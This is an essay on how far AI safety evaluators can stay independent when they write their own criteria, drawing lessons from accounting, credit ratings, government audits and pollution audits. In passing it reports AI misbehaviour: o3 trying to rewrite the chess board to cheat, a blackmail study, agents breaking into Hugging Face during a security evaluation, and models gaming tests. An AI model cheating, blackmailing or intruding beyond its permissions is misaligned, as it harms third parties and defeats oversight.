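Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, criticised research on AI "scheming", in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. They argue that most safety researchers are worried about AI, and so may be prone to see bad intentions in what a model does. A small, tight-knit group wrote most of the papers, which adds a risk of groupthink. Summerfield and colleagues say they want better evidence because they take the danger seriously.

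An example from Summerfield and colleagues shows how a belief can get into the criteria. Researchers had AI models play chess against a strong program and counted how often the models "hacked" the game. Their definition included making an unexpected move, on the theory that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent. Summerfield and colleagues accept that OpenAI's o3 often tried to cheat, because it attempted to rewrite the board position in 74% of games. But an unexpected move may just be a bad move, and a researcher who already expects models to cheat may not notice how broad the definition is.

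The method can have the same problem. In a study of blackmail, the researchers acknowledged that they had put the model under strong pressure and ruled out other ways for it to reach its goal. That is a defensible way to find out what a model might do in the worst case, but it shows little about how often a model would do it in ordinary use.

The researchers' worries about AI look less fanciful now than when Summerfield and colleagues were writing in July 2025. A year later, during a security evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in doesn't make the 2025 experiments any better, but it is a reason not to treat concern about AI as a bias in itself.

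The five threats don't cover sincere beliefs very well. The Code's definition of self-interest includes a "financial or other interest", so it could apply to someone whose reputation depends on a prediction coming true. But an auditor can remove a financial interest by selling shares, and an evaluator can't get rid of a belief that way. The Code's short list of biases is closer to the problem because it includes confirmation bias, the tendency to give more weight to evidence that supports what one already believes. The Code recommends consulting others, but that won't help much if they all believe the same thing.

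### The argument over effective altruism

Critics have connected these worries to effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good. Many effective altruists regard an AI catastrophe as one of the world's most important problems. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that many members of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that promotes independent evaluation, grew with effective altruist funding and share staff with each other and with the industry. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs another member, Guidelight, has worked for both OpenAI and Longview Philanthropy.

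In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticised the forum's independence rules, AEF-1. He says they don't cover recent jobs at the developer, past consulting or pending job offers, are lenient about family and friends, and allow donors to have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The accountants' Code deals with several of these. For instance, it bars people from the team if they held an influential job at the client during the period under review, and it requires firms to make team members report job negotiations with a client. Copying those rules would be fairly easy. But Bak-Coleman also says AEF-1 can't stop the hope of future access from influencing an evaluation, and the Code has no simple rule for that either.

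His two complaints imply opposite biases. Ties to the industry would tend to make an evaluator lenient, while money from people who fear AI would tend to make them strict. Both pressures might act on the same evaluator, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

Curi reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) that some White House officials and some AI executives think the existing evaluation groups are too close to the top AI companies. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to join METR, which investigated the incident.

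METR told Curi that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and it has said that it takes no funding from frontier developers. The timing is a reasonable defence under the Code, which requires independence during the period under review and until the practitioner issues the report. This defence would be weaker if METR's work for OpenAI were a continuing engagement, because the independence requirement would then continue too.

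Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside if it were held to an accountant's standard of independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. According to Gyges, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally count as conflicted. IESBA's rules are somewhat less strict about friends than about spouses. An accountant with a close friend among the client's directors has to consult their firm, which may remove them from the team or keep them away from the friend's area of work. METR could perhaps do the same, but this would be difficult if most of its staff had friends at the developer.

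The evaluators' broader reply is that their field has always been small and close-knit, and that people who have worked at frontier developers are well suited to testing frontier models. This is true, and the same reasoning applies to evaluators' beliefs as well as their friendships. Someone who has spent years studying how AI could go wrong has probably formed an opinion about whether it will, so excluding everyone with an opinion would leave evaluators who know little about the subject. The critics have opinions too. Bak-Coleman, who refers to "crank claims" that AI is poised to destroy humanity, would presumably set a different threshold from METR's.

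Developers tend to define independence in terms of money and control. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It said independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator could meet those conditions while believing that AI will probably kill everyone, or that the idea of AI killing everyone is nonsense.

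METR's record doesn't settle the dispute over its bias. It concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe, which would be surprising if its staff were determined to raise the alarm. But a critic who thinks METR is too friendly with OpenAI would have predicted the same verdict. Because METR set its own criteria, neither critic can use an established standard to show that an unbiased evaluator would have reached a different conclusion.

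## How have other professions handled evaluators who write their own criteria?

Credit rating agencies, government auditors and, until the 1930s, ordinary accountants have had to judge other people's work without a standard like IAS 2. The rating agencies kept control of their methods, the government auditors got public money and legal powers, and the accountants ended up with common rules. In some ways, AI evaluators have more in common with the rating agencies than with the accountants they are often compared to.

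### How one agency handed out AAA ratings

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Each agency writes its own method and decides what its grades mean, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. In March 2024 the US had ten registered agencies, and three of them (S&P, Moody's and Fitch) earned 91% of the revenue, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

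Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies rated many collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A bank creates a CDO by pooling loans or bonds and selling slices of the pool to investors. Investors in the top slice collect their money first and take losses last, so an agency may give that slice its best grade, AAA, even when the loans are mediocre. The bank wants the AAA slice to be as large as possible because investors accept a lower return on it. Banks could run the agencies' software before applying for a rating. If a bank and an agency couldn't agree, the bank could pay a small fee and try another.

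Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined how closely one of the three big rating agencies, which they didn't name, followed its own method. For 916 CDOs issued from 1997 to 2007, they compared the output of the agency's risk model with the rating the agency actually gave.

The researchers first checked that the agency's model was fairly ordinary by comparing it with a simple simulation that used averages of the agency's own inputs. The simulation put 58% of the average CDO in the AAA slice, compared with 63% in the agency's model, and the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.82.

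The agency gave AAA to 75.5% of the average CDO, 12.1 percentage points more than its model allowed. It adjusted the AAA share upwards in 84% of cases, with the largest increases going to the CDOs that did worst in the model. It raised the average AAA share from 42.6% to 69.4% in the bottom fifth and left it almost unchanged in the top fifth.

Some adjustment is legitimate. The agencies say openly that a committee makes the final decision, and a committee might consider factors the model didn't cover, such as the manager's experience, insurance or a reserve line of credit. Griffin and Tang found that these factors explained almost none of the variation in the adjustments.

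The agency also departed from its published default standards, which set the maximum default risk for each grade. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA notes met only the agency's standard for AA. Most new CDOs then began to meet the AAA standard exactly, although Griffin and Tang found no announcement of a change. They estimated that without the adjustments and the looser standard, the average AAA slice would have been rated BBB, eight steps lower.

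By the end of July 2009, only 36.9% of the AAA ratings were intact. CDOs with large adjustments did worse, though they should have held up better if the agency's adjustments had reflected useful knowledge about them. Griffin and Tang's results imply that each extra ten points of adjustment raised the odds of a more severe downgrade by 21% to 38%, depending on the controls.

The study covers one agency and can't rule out an unknown factor that justified the adjustments. It also doesn't establish a motive. US regulators had searched more than two million of the agencies' emails and found only a few embarrassing ones.

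Two later papers make an innocent explanation less likely. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments with different financial incentives at the same agency. The department that issued ratings made more favourable assumptions than the one that monitored the CDOs afterwards, and the CDOs the ratings department had treated most generously were more likely to be downgraded. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that agencies adjusted their ratings upwards when a competitor was more lenient.

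Outsiders can sometimes find signs of bias in evaluators who write their own criteria. Griffin and Tang could do it because they were able to compare the agency's ratings with its written model and published standard, and because many of the CDOs later failed. An AI evaluator who chooses a new method and threshold for each model leaves outsiders nothing similar to compare the verdict with.

### The rules for rating agencies

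After the crisis, Congress let rating agencies keep writing their own methods. It kept a ban, now in the U.S. Code, that prevents the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the states from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them. The SEC can still punish an agency that seriously breaks its own published procedures, and it must inspect every registered agency at least once a year. Similarly, an Illinois auditor will check whether a developer follows its own framework.

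Much of the rest is about disclosure. Under the SEC's *Policies, procedures, and internal controls* (2020), an agency's board must approve its methods. The agency must publish any material change with the reason for it, apply the change consistently, and announce significant errors. It must also consider, but doesn't have to adopt, three other measures: having people who didn't develop a method review it, consulting the public, and testing its models against past results. If these rules had applied in April 2007, the agency Griffin and Tang studied could not have quietly tightened its standard for new CDOs while keeping the looser one for old CDOs.

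The SEC (2021) treats payment by the issuer as a conflict of interest, but allows credit rating agencies to accept it if they disclose and manage the conflict. An agency may not issue a rating at the request of a client that provided 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. An AI evaluator that earned all its revenue from developers would need at least eleven clients to keep each one below that limit, and METR counted only twelve developers with a safety framework.

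For CDOs and similar products, the agency must also get the bank's written promise to give other registered agencies the information it provides for the rating. A rival can then publish its own rating without being hired. AI evaluators have no equivalent, since each usually has to negotiate its own access with the developer.

Congress also told the SEC to stop sales and marketing considerations from influencing ratings, and the rules it adopted keep sales staff out of rating work (SEC, 2014). SEC commissioner Luis Aguilar said at the time that inspections were still finding agencies that didn't follow their own methods (Treasury & Risk, *Credit Raters Face New SEC Rules*, 2014).

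The European Union (2024) goes further in its regulation on rating agencies. Analysts may not take part in fee negotiations, and their pay may not depend on how much revenue the agency earns from the companies it rates. Agencies must publish their methods and test them against historical experience. Before making a material change to a method, an agency must publish the proposal with its reasons and invite comments for a month.

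Under these rules, commercial pressure can still affect ratings through the methods that agencies use. ESMA (2023), the EU's markets regulator, reviewed how the three largest agencies in the EU had changed their methods for rating pools of company loans. The agencies had safeguards against conflicts over fees, but ESMA found that they did too little to stop commercial information from their discussions with the market influencing their methods. It told them to fix this where necessary. An analyst who never hears about fees can still give a generous rating in good faith by applying a method that the agency designed to win business.

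Most research on whether the rules worked looks at the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law behind many of the American ones. The results are mixed:

- Ahmed, Wang and Xu (2024) found that ratings became better at predicting defaults, at least partly because agencies relied more on firms' financial figures.
- Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam, in *Regulation, Asset Complexity, and the Informativeness of Credit Ratings*, measured how market prices reacted to rating changes. Ratings became more informative after the Act, but not for highly complex assets.
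- Duanmu and McBrayer (2024), in *Structural Drivers of Credit Rating Uncertainty*, found that agencies disagreed more often, and by more.
- Dimitrov, Palia and Tang concluded in 2015 that the Act had made ratings worse, according to *The Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on the Informational Content of Credit Ratings*.

More disagreement between the agencies isn't necessarily bad, since they may previously have been matching each other's leniency. The Act also made it easier to sue the agencies, so these studies can't isolate the effect of publishing methods or keeping sales staff away from ratings. Jankowitsch and colleagues' result is the most worrying for AI evaluation, because an AI model is more like a complex asset than an ordinary company bond.

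### Government auditors who choose their own criteria

In a performance audit, auditors assess whether a public programme works and gives value for money. Suppose an audit office wants to know if a visa department is too slow, and no law sets a time limit. The auditors could judge the department against its own target, its record last year, or the time a similar country takes, and the department might pass by one of these measures and fail by another. The auditors also do the measuring themselves, so performance audits are normally direct engagements.

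In the US, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programmes for Congress and writes the standards for such work, known as the Yellow Book. GAO revises them after public comment and advice from an outside council, according to *Government Auditing Standards* (2024). An older edition, *Field Work Standards for Performance Audits*, told auditors to identify possible criteria during planning. Identifying criteria early makes it harder to pick them later to suit the findings.

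The Yellow Book accepts many sources of criteria, including laws, an agency's own goals, expert opinion and the performance of similar bodies. The criteria must suit the audit's objectives, and the report must show what the auditors compared the programme with. The auditors must also get the views of the responsible officials and include them in the report, either by copying their written comments or by summarising them. If the officials object to something, the auditors either change the report or explain why they think the objection is wrong.

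Outside the US, many national audit offices follow standards from INTOSAI, their international organisation. Its performance audit standard, ISSAI 3000, is more explicit than the Yellow Book about discussing criteria. Auditors must discuss the criteria with the audited body while planning or carrying out the audit, but the auditors make the final choice. They must identify the criteria and their sources in the report, and let the audited body comment before publication. They must also record why they accepted or rejected its comments, but only in their working papers, so the Yellow Book does more to inform readers of a dispute.

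Sometimes GAO writes the criteria itself. Its guide to estimating the cost of government projects, first issued in 2009 after a public draft, sets out the steps of a good estimate, and GAO has since judged many agencies' estimates against it. GAO has an interest in defending its own guide, but it published the guide before using it in those audits and applies the same guide to different agencies. An agency that thinks the guide is wrong can say so in the audit report.

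These procedures would suit AI evaluation quite well. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors define criteria themselves instead of just checking the developer's chosen approach. It would also let the developer correct factual errors, but not influence the conclusions. An evaluator could adopt the government auditors' rules now by publishing its threshold in advance and printing the developer's objections.

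AI evaluators would find it harder to copy the government auditors' position. Congress funds GAO, so a department that gets a bad report can't stop paying for audits. GAO also has a legal right to federal agencies' records and can go to court to get them. Its head serves a single 15-year term, and only Congress can remove them. When GAO discusses criteria with a department, it doesn't have to accept the department's objections.

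A private AI evaluator has none of these legal protections. Even METR, which takes no money from frontier developers, needs their permission to test unreleased models. If METR discussed a strict threshold with a developer in advance, the developer could decline the test or offer access to a more lenient evaluator. Public money alone doesn't solve this. The UK's AI Security Institute had government funding from the start, but it began testing models by agreement with developers and had no legal power to require access.

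Government auditors do face pressure. Congress cut GAO's budget by about a quarter in the mid-1990s, and an audit office may hesitate to annoy the people who fund it. But the department GAO is auditing is usually not its main source of funding. And if GAO chose a poor criterion for the visa department, readers could learn about the dispute from the department's printed reply, but not who was right.

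### How American accountants got common rules

Before the 1930s, American companies could largely choose how to keep their accounts, and federal law generally didn't require an audit. Auditors judged for themselves which methods were acceptable. In 1917 the government published advice that the accountants' professional institute had drafted on checking balance sheets, but it was voluntary and mostly about procedures.

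After the stock market crash of 1929, a committee of the institute worked with the New York Stock Exchange on a remedy. George O. May, a partner at the accounting firm Price Waterhouse, chaired it. The committee considered and rejected a detailed set of rules for all companies. It proposed instead that each company choose its own accounting methods within broad limits, disclose them to shareholders, and use them consistently from year to year. In 1934 the institute's members approved six basic rules, one of which stopped companies from counting unrealised profits as income.

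Congress meanwhile passed the Securities Act of 1933, which required companies selling securities to the public to provide accounts certified by an independent accountant. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC, which could prescribe accounting methods but mostly left this to the profession. In 1938 the SEC announced that it would presume accounts misleading if they followed principles without "substantial authoritative support", even if the company disclosed those principles. Accountants now needed an authority to cite, and from 1939 a committee of the institute issued bulletins on accepted practice. Many of the bulletins still allowed several methods, and full-time standard-setters eventually replaced the committee.

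The McKesson & Robbins scandal broke in December 1938. The president of this large drug company was a convicted swindler living under a false name, and about $19 million of its $87 million in assets didn't exist, including drugs supposedly stored in Canadian warehouses. Price Waterhouse had audited the company for years. It had checked the paperwork but hadn't visited the warehouses or written to the supposed customers, because usual practice didn't require it then. In 1939 the institute made it normal procedure to attend stock counts and confirm debts with customers.

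More accounting principles wouldn't have prevented the McKesson & Robbins scandal. Everyone already agreed that a company shouldn't list drugs it didn't own, and no rule on valuing stock would have helped an auditor who never looked for the stock. The scandal led to better evidence, and is one reason the garden chair wholesaler's auditor has to attend the count. Common accounting principles, though often linked to the scandal, came mainly from pressure by the exchange and the SEC on companies and accountants to make accounts comparable. AI evaluators need rules on both evidence and criteria, because they disagree about how to test a model and about which result is dangerous.

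### Is AI evaluation just at an earlier stage?

Fathom calls financial auditing perhaps the closest analogy to AI assurance. It argues that every assurance profession took decades to build its standards, usually in response to failures and crises. On this view, AI evaluation is roughly where accounting was before 1933, and its lack of accepted criteria is normal and temporary.

This is partly true. Under developers' safety frameworks, each company chooses its own methods, publishes them and is supposed to stick to them, much as May's committee wanted companies to do with their accounts. The Illinois law makes a similar arrangement a legal duty. The history of accounting suggests that this stage needn't last, because the SEC decided within a few years that disclosing a poor method didn't excuse it. It also suggests that a profession can act quite quickly when a regulator threatens to write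 the rules itself.

Fathom acknowledges that the comparison is limited because an auditor examines a fixed set of books, while an AI system keeps changing. A more serious difference is that accountants could settle many of their disputes by convention. The wholesaler's remaining chairs are the same under either formula, so no fact about the world determines whether they are worth £120,000 or £128,000. If standard-setters required everyone to use first-in, first-out, £128,000 would become the correct figure. Investors who preferred the other formula could adjust for it, and the choice would put nobody in danger.

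A threshold for dangerous capabilities is partly a prediction about harm. If every evaluator adopts the same threshold and it is too high, they will all clear the same dangerous models.

The difference isn't absolute, because accountants make predictions too, such as how many customers will never pay their bills. People could also settle part of a danger threshold by convention, namely how much risk to accept. The rating agencies' standards involved both a convention and a prediction. For a seven-year CDO, Fitch's AAA standard allowed a 0.08% chance of default. Fitch could have chosen 0.1% instead without making a factual error. But judging whether a particular CDO met the standard required a prediction, and the agencies' predictions were badly wrong for a whole class of products at once.

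This makes credit rating a closer precedent than accounting. Rating agencies and AI evaluators both predict harm using criteria they often write themselves, and both depend on the companies they judge for fees or access. Agencies have had many chances to learn from their mistakes, because some borrowers default every year and the losses are usually bearable. This record of defaults makes the EU's requirement to test methods against historical experience workable. AI evaluators can check parts of their predictions, for example by testing whether a model helps novices with a harmless version of a laboratory task, but they have no yearly record of attacks to test the threshold against.

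## Which safeguards still work without accepted criteria?

Ordinary safeguards against biased auditors can work very well when everyone agrees what the auditor should measure and where the limit is. The best evidence comes from an experiment on pollution audits in India. Some of that experiment's safeguards would also help in AI evaluation, and one might help even more there, but others depend on a fixed limit and measurement method.

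### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the readings to the factory and the state regulator. Under the original system, the factory chose and paid the auditor.

Rules against bias already existed. An audit firm could serve the same plant for no more than three years in a row, and it could lose its certification for filing false reports. But the regulator, the auditors and the plants all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors were probably inventing readings.

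Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system with the regulator's help. Their sample was all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were due for this kind of audit. They randomly assigned 233 plants to the new system for two years and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

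- The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more, up to 52,500 rupees.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also repeated readings at some plants under the old system, whose auditors didn't know this might happen. The legal limit for particulates (fine dust from the boilers) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. The auditors reported that 93% of the plants were within the limit, and that 73% of the plants were at between 75% and 100% of it. The engineers found 59% of the plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, the old system's auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

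Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to do this. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the plants under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from more honest firms joining the experiment. Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they expected the regulator to find out about it.

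Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They also caution that the results may not apply to other industries.

The numerical limit made the false reports easier to detect, because a suspicious share of the dishonest auditors' readings fell just below it. That pattern alone wasn't proof, since plants might have been cleaning up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have chosen a limit that most plants could narrowly meet. But only 19% of the engineers' readings fell in the same narrow band, which ruled out both explanations. The comparison was fair because the engineers measured the same pollutants as the auditors, in the same places and with the same technology and procedures.

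Rechecking an AI evaluation this way would first require agreement on the method. In the invented virus test example, a model scored 38 with one attempt at each question and 52 with ten. If the evaluator allowed one attempt and the checker allowed ten, their scores would differ by 14 points even if both were honest. A dishonest evaluator also has less need to invent a score just below the threshold, because they can set the threshold just above the actual score.

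### Which ordinary safeguards need agreed criteria?

| Safeguard | Does it need agreed criteria? | What outsiders can check without them |
|---|---|---|
| No financial interest in the developer | No | Shareholdings and other business with the developer |
| Pay that doesn't depend on the result | No | The contract |
| Random assignment and central payment | No | How the draw worked and who paid |
| Second review | Partly | Calculations, records and stated reasons |
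| Rotation | Partly | How long the evaluator has worked for the developer |
| Rechecks and pay for accuracy | Yes | Only whether someone using the same method gets the same score |

Bans on shareholdings and result-dependent pay are easy to apply and leave little to argue about, and Illinois already has both. Brundage and colleagues would add cooling-off periods for people who move between the industry and audit work. But none of these rules affects the choice of test. An evaluator with no shares and a fixed fee can still allow the model only one attempt, perhaps out of habit or in the hope of another contract.

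Random assignment of evaluators might do more good in AI evaluation than random assignment of auditors did in Gujarat. Honest pollution auditors should all have got roughly the same readings, so random assignment helped mainly by stopping plants from picking dishonest ones. Honest AI evaluators can get different results from the same model because they use different criteria. Random assignment would therefore also stop a developer from in effect choosing its criteria by choosing its evaluator.

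The draw would also make the verdict depend partly on luck. The model in the invented example passed under four of the nine combinations of method and threshold, so if nine honest evaluators each used a different combination, the model would pass in 44% of random draws. Somebody would have to run the draw and hold the money, and nobody in AI evaluation does this yet.

Second reviews are weaker in AI than in Gujarat because the reviewer often reads the developer's account instead of measuring anything. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of its August report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it made no redactions. Such reviewers can find gaps in the argument, but they can't retake the readings as the engineers in Gujarat did.

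Rotating auditors didn't stop false reports in Gujarat, presumably because each new firm had the same reasons to please the plant as the last one. Without agreed criteria, rotation also makes scores harder to compare from year to year. If a developer's score falls from 52 to 38 in the year a new evaluator arrives, the models may have become safer, or the new evaluator may just allow fewer attempts. Changing auditors can also suit the company, as X's switch from FTI to BDO may have done.

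Paying AI evaluators for accuracy would probably backfire. The Gujarat auditors earned more when they agreed with engineers who had measured the actual pollution. An AI evaluator who earned more for agreeing with a second evaluator would have a reason to copy that evaluator's method, even if it was a bad one.

### Fixing the criteria in advance

Evaluators can't fit the threshold to the score if they publish the threshold before testing. Medical researchers do something similar when they register a trial and, before they have any results, name the outcome they will use to judge the drug. An AI evaluator would need to announce the number of attempts, the tools, any extra training, the scoring rules and the threshold, because it could choose anything it left out after seeing the score.

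Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows what can happen when a company sets a threshold without fixing how to measure against it. The company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is apparently a doubling of the pace. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company put the speed-up at less than double in the public version of the report. METR used one of Anthropic's indicators to calculate a speed-up of 1.97. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the early warning threshold. With a result so close to two, whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold could depend on the choice of measurement.

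Publishing the criteria early also doesn't stop an evaluator from choosing lenient ones. If a developer's last model scored 48, an evaluator can guess that the next one will score a little higher and announce a limit of 60. This is harder when the same published criteria apply to several developers, since a limit that suits one client may not suit another.

The main drawback of publishing tests is that developers can train their models on them. They might do this by accident if the questions end up on websites they collect training data from. A model might then score high only because it had memorised the answers, or low only because the developer had taught it to refuse those particular questions. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria from this kind of gaming.

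As a partial solution, the evaluator could publish its method and threshold but keep the questions secret. It could also publish a fingerprint of the question file, a short code that would change if anyone edited the file. An inspector could use it to confirm that the evaluator hadn't swapped the questions after seeing the results. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether the questions were any good, and a developer that knew their topic and format could still prepare its model for them.

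A fixed plan can also turn out to be wrong. Suppose an evaluator discovers halfway through that the model does much better with a simple search tool. Sticking to the plan would mean reporting a score the evaluator knows is too low. The evaluator should report both results and label the second as unplanned, so readers can decide how much weight to give it.

### Letting users choose the criteria

The people who will rely on a report could help choose the criteria. Some disagreements between evaluators are about which dangers matter most, and evaluators have no special authority on that. For example, a state emergency agency might worry most about a patient attacker who will spend months on a weapon. Telling the evaluator this before the test would largely settle whether to give the model one attempt or ten.

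Consulting users takes time, and many of them don't know enough to ask for the right test. Staufer and colleagues heard that policymakers had trouble finding time even to read the reports. The evaluator would probably draft a few options for users, and could steer their decision by choosing which options to include.

Users also have their own interests. An investor, or a company that wants to build products on a new model, may prefer a lenient test. People who live near the target of a future attack would want a strict one, but evaluators don't usually consult them.

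### Reporting more than one answer

Evaluators could also report results under more than one set of criteria. In the invented example, the evaluator could publish the full table of three methods and three thresholds, so that readers could see how much the verdict depended on the evaluator's choices. METR does something like this when it gives a model's time horizon at two levels of reliability.

Checking a score against more thresholds takes almost no work, since anyone with a score of 52 can compare it with 40, 50 or 60. Adding a method takes much more, because each one requires another round of testing, and training the model further before a test requires skilled staff, computing power and deeper access to the model.

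Reporting the number itself is often the easiest improvement. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that Anthropic would have informed its readers better by describing its speed-up as roughly two rather than less than two. A reader who knows the estimate is 1.97 can see that it is barely below two, so the verdict means little.

A table of verdicts is less useful to an official who has to decide by Friday whether to object to a release. The developer can also quote the result it likes best and ignore the other eight. The evaluator chooses which methods to include, so a table with three lenient methods could look thorough but be badly biased. But a critic could at least see which methods were missing and ask for them.

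### Rival evaluators

A developer could instead let two or more evaluators test the same model, preferably ones who expect different results. If an evaluator who thinks AI is very dangerous and one who thinks the danger is exaggerated both clear a model by their own methods, readers have good reason to believe them. If they disagree, their reasons would show roughly how wide the range of defensible criteria is.

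There may not be enough evaluators for this. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 reports that developers published about their models. The developers did 68% of the evaluations themselves. The same few outside evaluators worked on models from several developers, and some received funding from developers whose models they helped evaluate. A small set of donors, companies and governments provided much of the money, and rival evaluators with the same funders may not differ much from each other.

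Each extra evaluator also needs time with the model and access to secrets, which makes leaks more likely and may delay a release. Competition can also do harm if the developer chooses the evaluator. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang found that credit rating agencies became more generous when a competitor was more lenient. Rival evaluators would be more useful if neither needed the developer's approval to be rehired.

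### Evaluators inside the company

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that developers should improve their models more slowly and let outsiders confirm that they were spending enough time on safety. He proposed that each developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and he committed Anthropic to the proposal immediately.

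Krywko reported that the evaluators would have the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could redact proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive material, but it couldn't remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. By October, six METR employees were working in Anthropic's offices with the company's equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

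Six days after Amodei's essay, more than 100 people, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set five conditions:

- Evaluators should have editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Developers shouldn't own them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to their findings.
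- Each developer should embed several evaluation organisations and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company.
- Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. Developers may redact only certain kinds of sensitive material, and only for a limited time.
- Developers shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for "choosing reasonable evaluation methods" or reaching unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding.
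- Evaluators should get the same access as the senior employees who do similar risk assessments.

The conditions don't specify who sets the criteria. The fourth implies that evaluators choose their own methods, but it doesn't define "reasonable", so a developer that dislikes a strict test could argue that the test isn't protected. None of the conditions mentions thresholds. Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would check the company against its own commitments, so the company would have written the criteria. The signatories acknowledge that their list is incomplete and that far more work is needed.

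In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei's principles for legislation included embedded evaluators, testing, auditing and speed limits on AI that improves itself. Evaluators could hardly enforce those limits until someone had decided how to measure speed.

#### Friends at the next desk

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that embedded auditors get a desk and a badge, enjoy the Friday drinks, and find it hard to criticise staff who have almost become friends. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, called the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Under the accountants' Code, this would be a familiarity threat.

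Chiodo also thinks auditors need access to people more than documents, because a million documents are no more use to them than none. So the access that makes embedded evaluators better informed is also likely to make them friendlier with the company's staff. Moving evaluators to another company every year or so might help, though each replacement would have to learn how the new company works. Friendship matters more when the criteria are loose, because an evaluator can't change a legal limit of 150 milligrams for people they like, but may well accept those people's view of how many attempts are realistic.

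Gyges objects to the comparison with banks. A bank supervisor represents a regulator with legal powers, while METR has only the access that Anthropic agrees to give it. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job.

Three weeks after Anthropic announced the arrangement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a high-access assessment of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

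Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers had to trust METR's judgement on points where another evaluator might have disagreed. Buck, who works at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, calls this "evidence-laundering", meaning that a conclusion relies on facts the report doesn't state. He doesn't intend the term as an insult, since the practice may be the only way to use commercial secrets. Still, METR thought Anthropic might have crossed its own threshold, which is some evidence that closer access hadn't made METR agree with the company about everything.

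### Findings without an opinion

An evaluator who can't justify a verdict could leave it out. Accountants do this in agreed-upon procedures engagements, which the IAASB covers in its standard ISRS 4400 (Revised). The client and the practitioner agree on specific procedures, and the client acknowledges that they suit the purpose. The practitioner carries them out and reports the results as facts, without an opinion or any other form of assurance. The IAASB warns practitioners against words such as "certify" and "verify", because readers might mistake the findings for an assurance conclusion.

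A bank that lends to the chair wholesaler might ask an accountant to count the chairs in one warehouse and compare the total with the records. The accountant might report counting 3,950 chairs where the records show 4,000. The bank would decide whether the 50 missing chairs mattered.

The AI version might be an instruction to ask a model 200 specified questions, with ten attempts at each and a particular set of tools, and report the score. Another evaluator following the same instructions should get a similar result, so rechecks like those in Gujarat would work again. The evaluator would also have fewer judgements to make, which leaves less room for bias.

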